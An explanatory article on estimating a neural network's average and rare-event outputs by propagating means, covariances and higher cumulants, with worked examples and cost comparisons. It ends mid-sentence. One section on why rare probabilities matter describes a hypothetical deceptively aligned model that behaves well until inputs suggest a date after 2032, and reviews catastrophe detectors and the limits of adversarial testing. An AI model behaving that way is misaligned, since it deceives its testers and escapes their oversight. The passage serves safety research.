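# Estimating a neural network's average and rare outputs by propagating means, covariances and cumulants

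## What is being estimated, and why not simply run the network many times?

Cumulant propagation is a method for estimating a neural network's average output over a whole probability distribution of inputs, without running the network on any of them. The usual method, sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. Cumulant propagation instead starts with a short statistical summary of the inputs and uses the network's weights to compute a summary of the values in each layer in turn. The final summary gives the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the method for simple arithmetic circuits in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed it for wide networks with random weights and compared it with sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Both papers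 come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC mainly hopes to use the method to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in testing.

### The network and the target

The networks here are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), about the plainest kind there is. Each hidden layer takes a list of $n$ numbers, multiplies it by an $n \times n$ matrix of weights, and applies the same simple function $\phi$ to every entry of the result. The default $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With $L$ hidden layers and a last matrix at the end, the network computes

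$$f(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\Big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big)\Big).$$

The network has width $n$ and depth $L$, and the numbers it computes at each layer are that layer's activations.

Once the weights are fixed, the only randomness comes from the input $X$. An input distribution specifies exactly how likely each input is. In the main setting of Wu and colleagues, $X$ is a list of $n$ independent draws from the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The activations are then random variables too, and the goal is to estimate the expected output, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.

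Requiring an exact specification of the input distribution limits the possible applications, since nobody can write down the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues have in mind board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, which can be described formally. The restriction on outputs is milder, because a researcher who cares about a loss (a score for how badly the output misses its goal) can often treat the loss function as one more step of the network and estimate its expected value.

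A single ReLU neuron with one standard Gaussian input $Z$ shows why we might expect to do better than sampling. Its expected output is an integral with a known answer, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Averaging ten thousand random runs would typically get within about 0.006 of that, while the formula gives the exact value with almost no computation. A network with hundreds of neurons in each of several layers has no such simple formula, but it might still have a good approximation that takes less computation than sampling.

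The probability of a rare output is the same kind of quantity. Let $C$ be a test that equals 1 when the output has some property and 0 when it does not. If the property turns up with probability $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(f(X))] = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p.$$

A method for estimating expected outputs can, in principle, also estimate probabilities. Wu and colleagues do this by replacing the last ReLU with a step function that gives 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected output is the probability that the input exceeds 3.

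Much of the mathematical theory of wide networks concerns an average over random weights, with the input held fixed. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021), for example, studies how the output varies across an ensemble of networks at initialization. This is easy to confuse with the average estimated here, which is over inputs, with the weights held fixed. Physicists call the average within one fixed system "quenched" and the average over systems "annealed".

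The two can be far apart. For example, a standard way to initialize a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is to draw its weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. Averaged over the weights, every output is exactly zero, because each last-layer weight is as likely to be negative as positive. But for any one draw of the weights, the average over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, and individual outputs vary around that average by about 1.2. The annealed average of zero is therefore correct but gives no information about a particular network.

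*Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (2026) proves a theorem that involves the same gap. It considers the outputs of a deep random network on an input and on a noisy copy of it. Within one fixed network, the covariance of the two outputs tends to zero. A separate result covers the correlation over the random networks, and any correlation that remains there must come from the average output differing between networks. Cumulant propagation tries to compute that network-specific average.

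To score their method, Wu and colleagues draw several networks with random weights. They estimate each network's expected output from its own weights, then average the squared errors across networks. Their accuracy figures therefore describe typical random networks, though each estimate is for a particular one.

### What sampling costs

Monte Carlo sampling draws $N$ independent inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the outputs. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated attempts. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $N$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ and halving it takes four times as many runs. Wu and colleagues divide the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) by $\sigma^2$, so Monte Carlo scores exactly $1/N$, which serves as the baseline for other methods.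 Since one run through a layer takes about $n^2$ multiplications, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations at a given depth.

Running the network many times on random inputs, known as Monte Carlo sampling, is a strong baseline. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out that its accuracy does not depend on the number of input dimensions or on how irregular the region is where the event occurs. Methods that lay a grid over the input space become impractical after a handful of dimensions.

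Small probabilities are its weak spot. The 0/1 test has variance $p(1-p)$, so the estimated probability has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. That looks reassuringly tiny when $p$ is tiny, but the error that matters is the error as a fraction of $p$:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

The expected number of hits in $N$ runs is $Np$. Estimating $p$ to within about 10 percent takes 100 expected hits, or $100/p$ runs.

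Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave each of their estimators a budget of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ model runs and tested them on outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wilson Wu of the 2026 paper, and none of the estimators in that study propagated cumulants through a language model.) For an output with probability $10^{-7}$, the expected number of hits from random sampling is $65{,}536 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 0.007. More than 99 times in 100, there are no hits and the estimate is zero. About once in 150 attempts, there is a single hit and the estimate is $1/65{,}536$, which is some 150 times too high. These estimates are correct on average, but none of them is close to the true probability. Reducing the error to 10 percent would take a billion runs.

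When $p$ is below roughly $1/N$, Monte Carlo has a larger mean squared error than always guessing zero. Monte Carlo's is $p(1-p)/N$, while the guess's is $p^2$. In the worked case, Monte Carlo's typical error is about twelve times that of guessing zero. A Monte Carlo estimate of zero also gives little information about how small $p$ is. Wu and Hilton observe that it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

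The main long-standing remedy is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then reweights the results to correct for this. According to *Safe Start* (2026), with such variance reduction the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$ in favourable cases. But the sampler still has to find inputs that produce the event, which may be the hard part for the behaviours that worry ARC.

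### Why such small probabilities matter

Suppose an AI system does something disastrous on one query in ten million. Testers who try 65,536 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a service that answers a billion queries would produce it a hundred times on average. This is the simplest case, where the problem arises even though nothing changes between testing and use.

The worry gets worse if the inputs change. An attacker may search for bad inputs, or the system itself may behave differently in testing and deployment. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year, behaves perfectly if they point to a date before 2032, and does something else entirely if they don't. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. ARC calls a system "deceptively aligned"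 if it behaves well in training in order to misbehave later.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post by Mark Xu, makes the case for estimation. Its example is an AI engineering assistant $M$ that must never propose, say, a doomsday device, together with a catastrophe detector $C$ that outputs 1 when a proposal would cause large-scale harm. Training mostly improves average behaviour and can leave the probability of $C(M(x)) = 1$ poorly controlled. Adversarial training, in which a team hunts for bad inputs and trains the model on them, helps only with inputs the team can find, and even billions of samples might not include a bad one. An estimate that did not depend on finding such an input could still detect the risk, and developers might also train the model to lower the estimated risk. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation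 for wide random MLPs* notes that ordinary training may never sample a rare dangerous event, in which case the event has no influence on the finished model.

A member of Hilton's audience asked why a probability under today's inputs should matter if the real danger is that inputs will change. Hilton answered that testers should pick a much broader distribution. They do not know who will be president in 2032, so they randomize the name and other details until at least a small part of the distribution would convince the model. They then need only estimate a small probability, which is easier than producing the one convincing document. That seems right, but the method then depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and estimating the probability is the part of the problem that can be stated mathematically. Xu concedes that a deceptive system might be waiting for a particular input that no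 tester could anticipate, and that nobody yet knows how to build the detector $C$.

Looking inside the network might help with that part. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives a toy example. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The detector then fires with probability $10^{-18}$, so seeing it fire once would take around $10^{18}$ samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million samples.

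### Means, covariances and cumulants

That example relies on independence. Activations in a real network depend on the same inputs, so they are rarely independent, and any method that works from the weights has to track how they depend on each other.

The simplest record of dependence is the covariance,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

which is positive when $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high as the other is low. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance. For a layer of $n$ neurons the means form a list of length $n$ and the covariances form an $n \times n$ matrix.

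Covariances describe only pairs of variables, but three or more variables can be dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, each scored as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Z = XY$. Every pair of these variables is independent and so has covariance zero, yet any two of them determine the third.

Cumulants extend the series so as to catch this. Their definition runs through partitions, the ways of splitting a list of variables into groups. The expected product of the variables equals a sum over all partitions, where each partition contributes the product of the cumulants $\kappa$ of its groups:

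$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \cdots X_k] = \sum_{\pi}\ \prod_{S \in \pi} \kappa(X_i : i \in S).$$

One variable has one partition, so $\kappa(X) = \mathbb{E}[X]$, the mean. Two variables have two, which gives $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X,Y)$ and makes $\kappa(X,Y)$ the covariance. Three variables have five:

$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Z)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(Y,Z)\kappa(X) + \kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

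Solving for the last term and simplifying gives the third-order cumulant, which turns out to be the average product of the three variables' deviations from their means $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$:

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big].$$

The third cumulant is the three-way average minus the part due to the means and covariances. For the coins, all the means and covariances are zero and $XYZ$ always equals 1, so the third cumulant is 1.

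Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and its cumulants of order three and above are all zero. Non-zero higher-order cumulants therefore measure how, and how far, a distribution departs from the Gaussian with the same means and covariances. An estimator that tracks cumulants only up to some order can set the rest to zero by default, which is one version of the "presumption of independence" in the title of Christiano, Neyman and Xu's paper.

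The calculation has to stop at some order of cumulant because the number of cumulants grows rapidly with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The higher-order cumulants also do not stay at zero. In the one-neuron example, the input is exactly Gaussian, but the ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which gives the output a third cumulant of about 0.33.

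## How do a mean and a covariance matrix pass through a layer?

Multiplying by a layer's weight matrix changes means and covariances by a simple, exact rule. The activation function $\phi$ is harder to handle, because its mean output depends on the whole distribution of its input $Z$. Covariance propagation therefore treats $Z$ as Gaussian at every layer.

A very small network shows how much accuracy this costs. It has two independent standard Gaussian inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

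$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

The expected output is about 0.153. The methods below give estimates between 0.197 and 0.329, and each part of the error comes from a different assumption.

### The matrix multiplication

Let $X$ be the list of numbers entering a layer, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The layer first computes the pre-activations $Z = WX$. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum, so its mean is the same weighted sum of the means, and the covariance of two pre-activations is a double sum over the old covariances:

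$$\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = \sum_k W_{ik}\,\mu_k, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j) = \sum_{k,l} W_{ik}\,\Sigma_{kl}\,W_{jl}.$$

In matrix form, the mean becomes $W\mu$ and the covariance becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$. This holds exactly for any distribution with finite variances. If the layer also adds a constant bias to each neuron, the mean shifts by that amount and the covariance stays the same.

Neurons that share inputs become correlated even when the inputs are independent. In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$ because both contain $x_1$. Correlations in a wide random network are usually much weaker. Two neurons in its first layer have independent random weights, so the products $W_{ik}W_{jk}$ mostly cancel, leaving a typical correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.06 at width 256.

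### The ReLU

Let $Y$ be one pre-activation, treated as Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $t = \mu/\sigma$. Write $g(t) = e^{-t^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for the height of the standard Gaussian curve at $t$, and $G(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $t$. The ReLU passes $Y$ on when it is positive, which happens when the standardized variable $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ exceeds $-t$. The mean output is therefore

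$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)] = \int_{-t}^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma z)\, g(z)\, dz = \mu\, G(t) + \sigma\, g(t),$$

and the same integral with $(\mu + \sigma z)^2$ in place of $\mu + \sigma z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)^2] = (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)\, G(t) + \mu\sigma\, g(t).$$

The variance of the output is its mean square minus the square of its mean. For a standard Gaussian input, the output has mean 0.399, mean square 0.5 and variance 0.341. A neuron whose mean input is two standard deviations below zero nearly always outputs zero, and its average output is about $0.008\sigma$.

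Frey and Hinton published these formulas, and similar ones for other kinds of unit, in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (1998). They were training networks to model images, such as patterns of bars, and approximated the unknown states of the hidden units by independent Gaussians. Their training method needed the mean and variance of every unit's output, which the formulas gave without sampling.

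### Carrying variances only

The formulas need each neuron's variance, and the cheapest way to get it is to assume that the neurons in the previous layer were uncorrelated. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, did this for image networks. They wanted each prediction to come with a measure of its uncertainty, so they modelled the input as the image plus Gaussian noise and carried one mean and one variance per neuron through the network in a single pass. With no cross terms, the variance of pre-activation $i$ is

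$$\sigma_i^2 = \sum_k W_{ik}^2\, v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of input $k$ to the layer. (Readers who want to use the ReLU formulas should take them from Frey and Hinton. The variance formula printed by Gast and Roth has $\mu$ where $\mu^2$ belongs, which makes the variance negative at, for example, $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$.)

The simplest algorithm of Wu and colleagues, mean propagation, carries even less. It keeps the vector of means and a single number $s^2$, the average variance in the layer:

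1. Start with $\mu = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$, which describe the standard Gaussian input.
2. At each matrix, replace $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and give neuron $i$ the variance $\sigma_i^2 = s^2 \sum_k W_{ik}^2$.
3. At each activation function, compute $a_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)]$ and $b_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)^2]$ for a Gaussian $Y_i$ with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The new mean is $a_i$, and the new $s^2$ is the average of $b_i - a_i^2$ over the layer.
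4. After the last matrix, return $\mu$.

Even estimating the mean requires some record of the variance, because a ReLU's average output depends on the variance of its input. If the input has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is $0.399\sigma$, so an error in $\sigma$ becomes an error in the next layer's means. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call a version that carries only the means "mean propagation". Wu and colleagues use an average variance to match their general scheme, though they point out that keeping a separate variance for every neuron would be more accurate.

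In the two-neuron example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean zero. Treating them as uncorrelated gives the difference a variance of $0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682$ and a standard deviation of 0.826, so the estimated output is $0.399 \times 0.826 = 0.329$. Using a separate variance for each neuron gives the same answer here, because the two variances are equal.

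That is more than twice the true value. Both neurons tend to be high when $x_1$ is high, so much of their variation cancels in the difference, and ignoring their covariance misses this cancellation. The error can be arbitrarily large. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of a layer with $m$ identical copies of one standard Gaussian input, which the next layer averages. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent gives $1/m$.

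### Adding the covariances

To include the covariances, we need to know how the activation function changes them. Hermite coefficients describe this. For a Gaussian $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the coefficient of degree $k$ is

$$\hat\phi_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where the $\mathrm{He}_k$ are the Hermite polynomials: $\mathrm{He}_0(t) = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1(t) = t$, $\mathrm{He}_2(t) = t^2 - 1$ and so on. The coefficient of degree zero is the mean output. The first is the slope of the straight line that best fits $\phi$ over the values $Y$ is likely to take, and it also equals the average slope of $\phi$. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its first Hermite coefficient is the probability that it is on:

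$$\hat\phi_1 = G(\mu/\sigma).$$

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, proved a formula for the covariance of two activations when the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. In the notation of Hermite coefficients it reads

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i), \phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\; \hat\phi_k^{(i)}\, \hat\phi_k^{(j)}\; \mathrm{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j)^k,$$

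where the superscripts mean that each neuron's coefficients use its own mean and variance. The formula covers any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, as long as the mean output and its derivatives exist. Earlier researchers had exact results for special cases or approximations for particular functions. For step functions, Wu and colleagues trace the series back to a 1941 paper by Maurice Kendall.

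The leading term is $\hat\phi_1^{(i)}\hat\phi_1^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)$. It amounts to replacing each activation function by its best straight line, which multiplies the covariance by the two slopes. The later terms account for the curvature. For two ReLUs with mean-zero, variance-one inputs and correlation $\rho$, the series begins

$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{48\pi} + \cdots$$

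The second term is $\rho/\pi$ times the first. In a random layer with 256 neurons, the correlation $\rho$ is typically 0.06, so the second term is about 2 percent of the first, and one term is usually enough. At $\rho = 0.707$, the second term is 23 percent of the first.

Wright and colleagues measured the error from cutting the series off after a few terms. They compared the truncated series with numerical integration for two ReLU inputs with variance 1, correlation 0.5 and means ranging from $-5$ to 5. The largest error in the covariance was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An earlier approximation, published in 2019 by Anqi Wu and others, was off by up to 0.116.

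The series also applies to a single neuron's variance, but it converges slowly there because $\rho = 1$ however wide the layer is. For a standard Gaussian input to a ReLU, the leading term gives a variance of 0.25, when the true value is 0.341. The covariance propagation algorithm of Wu and colleagues therefore treats the two cases differently:

1. Start with $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma = I$, the identity matrix.
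2. At each matrix, replace $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^\top$.
3. At each activation function, compute $a_i$ and $b_i$ as in mean propagation, using $\Sigma_{ii}$ as the variance, and also the first Hermite coefficient $c_i$.
4. Set the new mean to $a_i$ and the new variance to $b_i - a_i^2$. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the old covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ by $c_i c_j$.
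5. After the last matrix, return $\mu$.

In the example, each ReLU is on half the time, so $c_1 = c_2 = 0.5$ and the covariance of the two activations comes out as $0.25 \times 0.707 = 0.177$. The variance of their difference is then $0.682 - 2 \times 0.177 = 0.328$, the standard deviation is 0.573, and the estimate is $0.399 \times 0.573 = 0.229$. Including the covariance removes more than half of the error.

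### Exact covariances

Part of the remaining error comes from stopping the series after one term. Kuang and Lin avoid the series by deriving an exact formula for the covariance of two ReLUs with jointly Gaussian inputs of any means and variances. They first work out the covariance for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and then obtain the ReLU as a limit of ever more sharply bent GELUs. (For the ReLU they also point to another derivation, in a 1990 paper by Bengt Muthén on censored variables.) The formula contains the probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given values, which takes a short one-dimensional numerical integral to evaluate. When both means are zero and both variances are one, it reduces to

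$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2\pi} + \rho\left(\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}\right) - \frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

At $\rho = 0.707$, the three parts give a covariance of $0.1125 + 0.2652 - 0.1592 = 0.2185$, compared with 0.177 from the leading term alone. The difference of the two activations now has variance 0.245 and standard deviation 0.495, which lowers the estimate to 0.197. Most of this improvement comes from the second term of the series, since two terms give an estimate of 0.199 and four give 0.198.

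The exact formula should matter most where neurons are strongly correlated. Kuang and Lin compared it with truncated series on eleven small data sets, using Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random variables. On the two data sets they highlight, the series became more accurate with each added term, up to five, and the exact formula was more accurate still. Correlations are weak in wide random networks, and Wu and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that using exact covariances in these networks would barely change the mean squared error.

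Kuang and Lin also extended the method to residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to the usual output. This requires the covariance between a ReLU's output and another neuron's input, which is exactly the covariance of the two inputs times the probability that the ReLU is on.

### The Gaussian assumption

With exact covariances, the example's estimate is still 29 percent too high. The means, variances and covariance of the two activations are now correct, so all the remaining error comes from the last step, which treats their difference as Gaussian.

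A symmetry argument gives the true answer. Write $D = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. The distance between $z_1$ and $z_2$ splits into a part above zero, which is $|D|$, and a part below zero. Flipping the signs of both inputs swaps the two parts and leaves the input distribution unchanged, so each part has the same average and

$$\mathbb{E}|D| = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}|z_1 - z_2|.$$

The difference $z_1 - z_2$ is exactly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.765, so its mean absolute value is $0.798 \times 0.765 = 0.611$, and $\mathbb{E}|D|$ is half of this, 0.305. Since $D$ is as likely to be positive as negative, the expected output is half of $\mathbb{E}|D|$, or 0.153.

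The distribution of $D$ is far from Gaussian. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are negative for 37.5 percent of inputs, and $D$ is then exactly zero. With so many zeros, the other values must be more spread out to give the same variance as a Gaussian, and the average absolute value of $D$ is smaller than the Gaussian's. Since $D$ is symmetric, its third cumulant is zero and the first correction comes from the fourth.

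Covariance propagation should do better than this in a wide network. Each pre-activation there sums hundreds of activations, and the central limit theorem suggests that a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian. In the first layer, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian because they are weighted sums of Gaussian inputs. The estimated mean is therefore exact for any network with one hidden layer, and errors begin with the second hidden layer.

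Two proofs bound the error in deeper networks. For random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of covariance propagation falls at least as fast as $1/n^2$ as the width $n$ grows. Kuang and Lin prove that, for smooth activation functions with bounded derivatives, the error of their method falls as the fourth power of the input's standard deviation when the input noise is small. They measure the error by how far the estimated distribution can change the average of a smooth function. Halving the noise cuts this error about sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for linearization, the common shortcut of replacing the whole network by its tangent at the mean input. Neither proof covers the ReLU, which is not a polynomial and has a slope that jumps at zero. In 2024, Wright and colleagues listed a theory of when the Gaussian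 approximation applies among the open questions.

A counterexample from Kuang and Lin shows that the Gaussian approximation can produce an arbitrarily large error. A hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron switches on only if that value exceeds 3, which never happens. But the hidden value has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3 percent of the time. The resulting error grows with the output weight.

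### Cost

Mean propagation multiplies a vector by an $n \times n$ matrix twice at each layer, once using the weights and once using their squares. The number of operations therefore grows as $n^2$, as it does when running the network once. Tracking a separate variance for each neuron also takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. Covariance propagation computes $W\Sigma W^\top$, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations with ordinary matrix multiplication.

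The method used for the activation function hardly affects the total number of operations. Keeping $k$ terms of the series takes about $kn^2$ operations, and the exact formula takes a fixed number for each of the $n^2$ pairs. Both are small compared with $n^3$ in a wide layer.

| Method | What it carries | Covariances after the ReLU | Cost per layer | Estimate in the example (truth: 0.153) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
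| Gast and Roth | means and separate variances | set to zero | $n^2$ | 0.329 |
| Mean propagation, Wu and colleagues | means and one average variance | set to zero | $n^2$ | 0.329 |
| Covariance propagation, Wu and colleagues | means and all covariances | leading term | $n^3$ | 0.229 |
| Wright and colleagues, four terms | means and all covariances | first four terms | $n^3$ | 0.198 |
| Kuang and Lin | means and all covariances | exact | $n^3$ | 0.197 |

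Kuang and Lin timed their method on a residual network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons. The method took 88 milliseconds, while running the network on 65,536 evenly spread inputs took 1.8 seconds. They used the sampling run as their reference for the true answer, so the comparison does not show which method is faster at equal accuracy.

Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, gives a fairer comparison. For ReLU networks, Wu and colleagues count about $4n^2$ FLOPs per layer for mean propagation, about $7n^3$ for covariance propagation, and about $2n^2$ for one run of the network. At width 256, mean propagation therefore takes about as many FLOPs as two random runs, and covariance propagation about as many as 900. Covariance propagation is worth using at that width only if it is more accurate than the average of 900 runs.

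## How are third- and higher-order cumulants carried through a network?

The remaining error in the two-neuron example comes from treating a non-Gaussian variable as Gaussian, so the obvious fix is to carry some higher-order cumulants through the network as well. The Alignment Research Center describes its 2026 algorithm for this as the same high-level method it introduced in 2022, with new details. Without those details, the error does not shrink as the network gets wider.

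### The 2022 algorithm

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes the method for arithmetic circuits, which start from inputs and constants and then only add or multiply pairs of earlier values. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm goes through the values in order and computes each new value's cumulants from those of the earlier ones.

Sums are easy, since $\kappa(A+B, C, \ldots) = \kappa(A, C, \ldots) + \kappa(B, C, \ldots)$. Products are harder. The mean of a product and its covariance with a third variable are

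$$\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B] + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(AB, C) = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,C) + \mathbb{E}[B]\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,C) + \kappa(A,B,C).$$

Both rules are exact, but the covariance rule needs a third-order cumulant, the rule for third-order cumulants needs fourth-order ones, and so on. The algorithm stops this by setting every cumulant it does not track to zero.

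Suppose a circuit computes $z^6$ from one standard Gaussian input $z$ by forming $w = z^2$, then $u = w^2$, then $uw$. The true average is 15. Propagating means alone gives 0, because the mean of $z \cdot z$ is estimated as $0 \times 0$. Adding covariances gives the correct mean of 1 and variance of 2 for $w$, and the correct mean of 3 for $u$. But it gives a covariance of 4 between $u$ and $w$ instead of 12, so the final estimate is $3 \times 1 + 4 = 7$. The missing 8 is the third cumulant of $w$. Tracking cumulants only up to order three does not recover it, because the rule for $\kappa(w,w,w)$ uses the fourth-order cumulant $\kappa(z,z,w,w)$. Tracking them up to order four gives exactly 15.

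Zero is a reasonable guess for an unknown higher-order cumulant because a Gaussian, whose cumulants above second order are all zero, has the largest entropy of all distributions with given means and covariances. Without further information, there is also no reason to expect the cumulant to be positive rather than negative. The 2022 algorithm also accepts a list of particular cumulants to track, which could save a lot of computation if a few of them matter much more than the rest.

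Setting uncomputed cumulants to zero by default can produce impossible answers. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, that $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = 0.9$, and that nobody has computed $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. Setting it to zero makes the average of $(X - 2Y + Z)^2$ equal to $-1.2$, but a square cannot have a negative average. (The missing covariance has to be at least 0.62.) Tracking every covariance prevents this failure, but the same problem occurs at higher orders. If $X$ has variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100, and all its other cumulants are set to zero, the average of $(100X - X^3)^2$ is about $-9{,}000$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives no way to fix this at higher orders without an exponential slowdown.

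A ReLU also cannot be written as a combination of sums and products. Wu and colleagues therefore work with whole layers, and their rule for the activation function covers ReLUs and most other common activation functions. They track cumulants up to a maximum order $K$. Mean propagation is the case $K=1$, and covariance propagation is the case $K=2$.

### The matrix multiplication

Cumulants pass through a weight matrix exactly. If $Z = WX$, then

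$$\kappa(Z_{i_1}, \ldots, Z_{i_k}) = \sum_{j_1, \ldots, j_k} W_{i_1 j_1} \cdots W_{i_k j_k}\; \kappa(X_{j_1}, \ldots, X_{j_k}).$$

The cumulants of order $k$ form a tensor, an array with $k$ indices. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ transforms this tensor by multiplying each index by its own copy of $W$. For $k=2$, this gives the output covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance.

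Evaluating the sum directly would take about $n^{2k}$ operations, because each of the $n^k$ entries is a sum of $n^k$ terms. Multiplying in one copy of $W$ at a time takes far fewer, about $n^{k+1}$ for each of the $k$ passes. The highest order, $K$, dominates the total, so the number of operations per layer grows as $n^{K+1}$.

Based on the operation counts that Wu and colleagues give for ReLU networks, propagating cumulants through a layer of width 256 still takes roughly as much computation as 100,000 random runs through the layer at $K=3$, and 18 million at $K=4$. These counts assume code that uses the tensors' symmetry to compute each distinct entry only once, but at that width there are about 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants.

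### The activation function

The Hermite coefficients $\hat\phi_k$ from covariance propagation are the coefficients of a series for the activation function itself:

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{\hat\phi_k}{k!}\, \sigma^k\, \mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Stopping this Hermite expansion at degree $k$ gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error when the input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a ReLU whose input has mean zero, the coefficients of degree 0 to 4 are

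$$0.399\,\sigma, \qquad 0.5, \qquad \frac{0.399}{\sigma}, \qquad 0, \qquad -\frac{0.399}{\sigma^3}.$$

Each activation is now a sum of polynomials in a pre-activation, and the cumulants of polynomials follow from the cumulants of the variables inside them. Keeping track of the many resulting terms is a matter of combinatorics. Wu and colleagues organize them with what they call the diagram summation formula:

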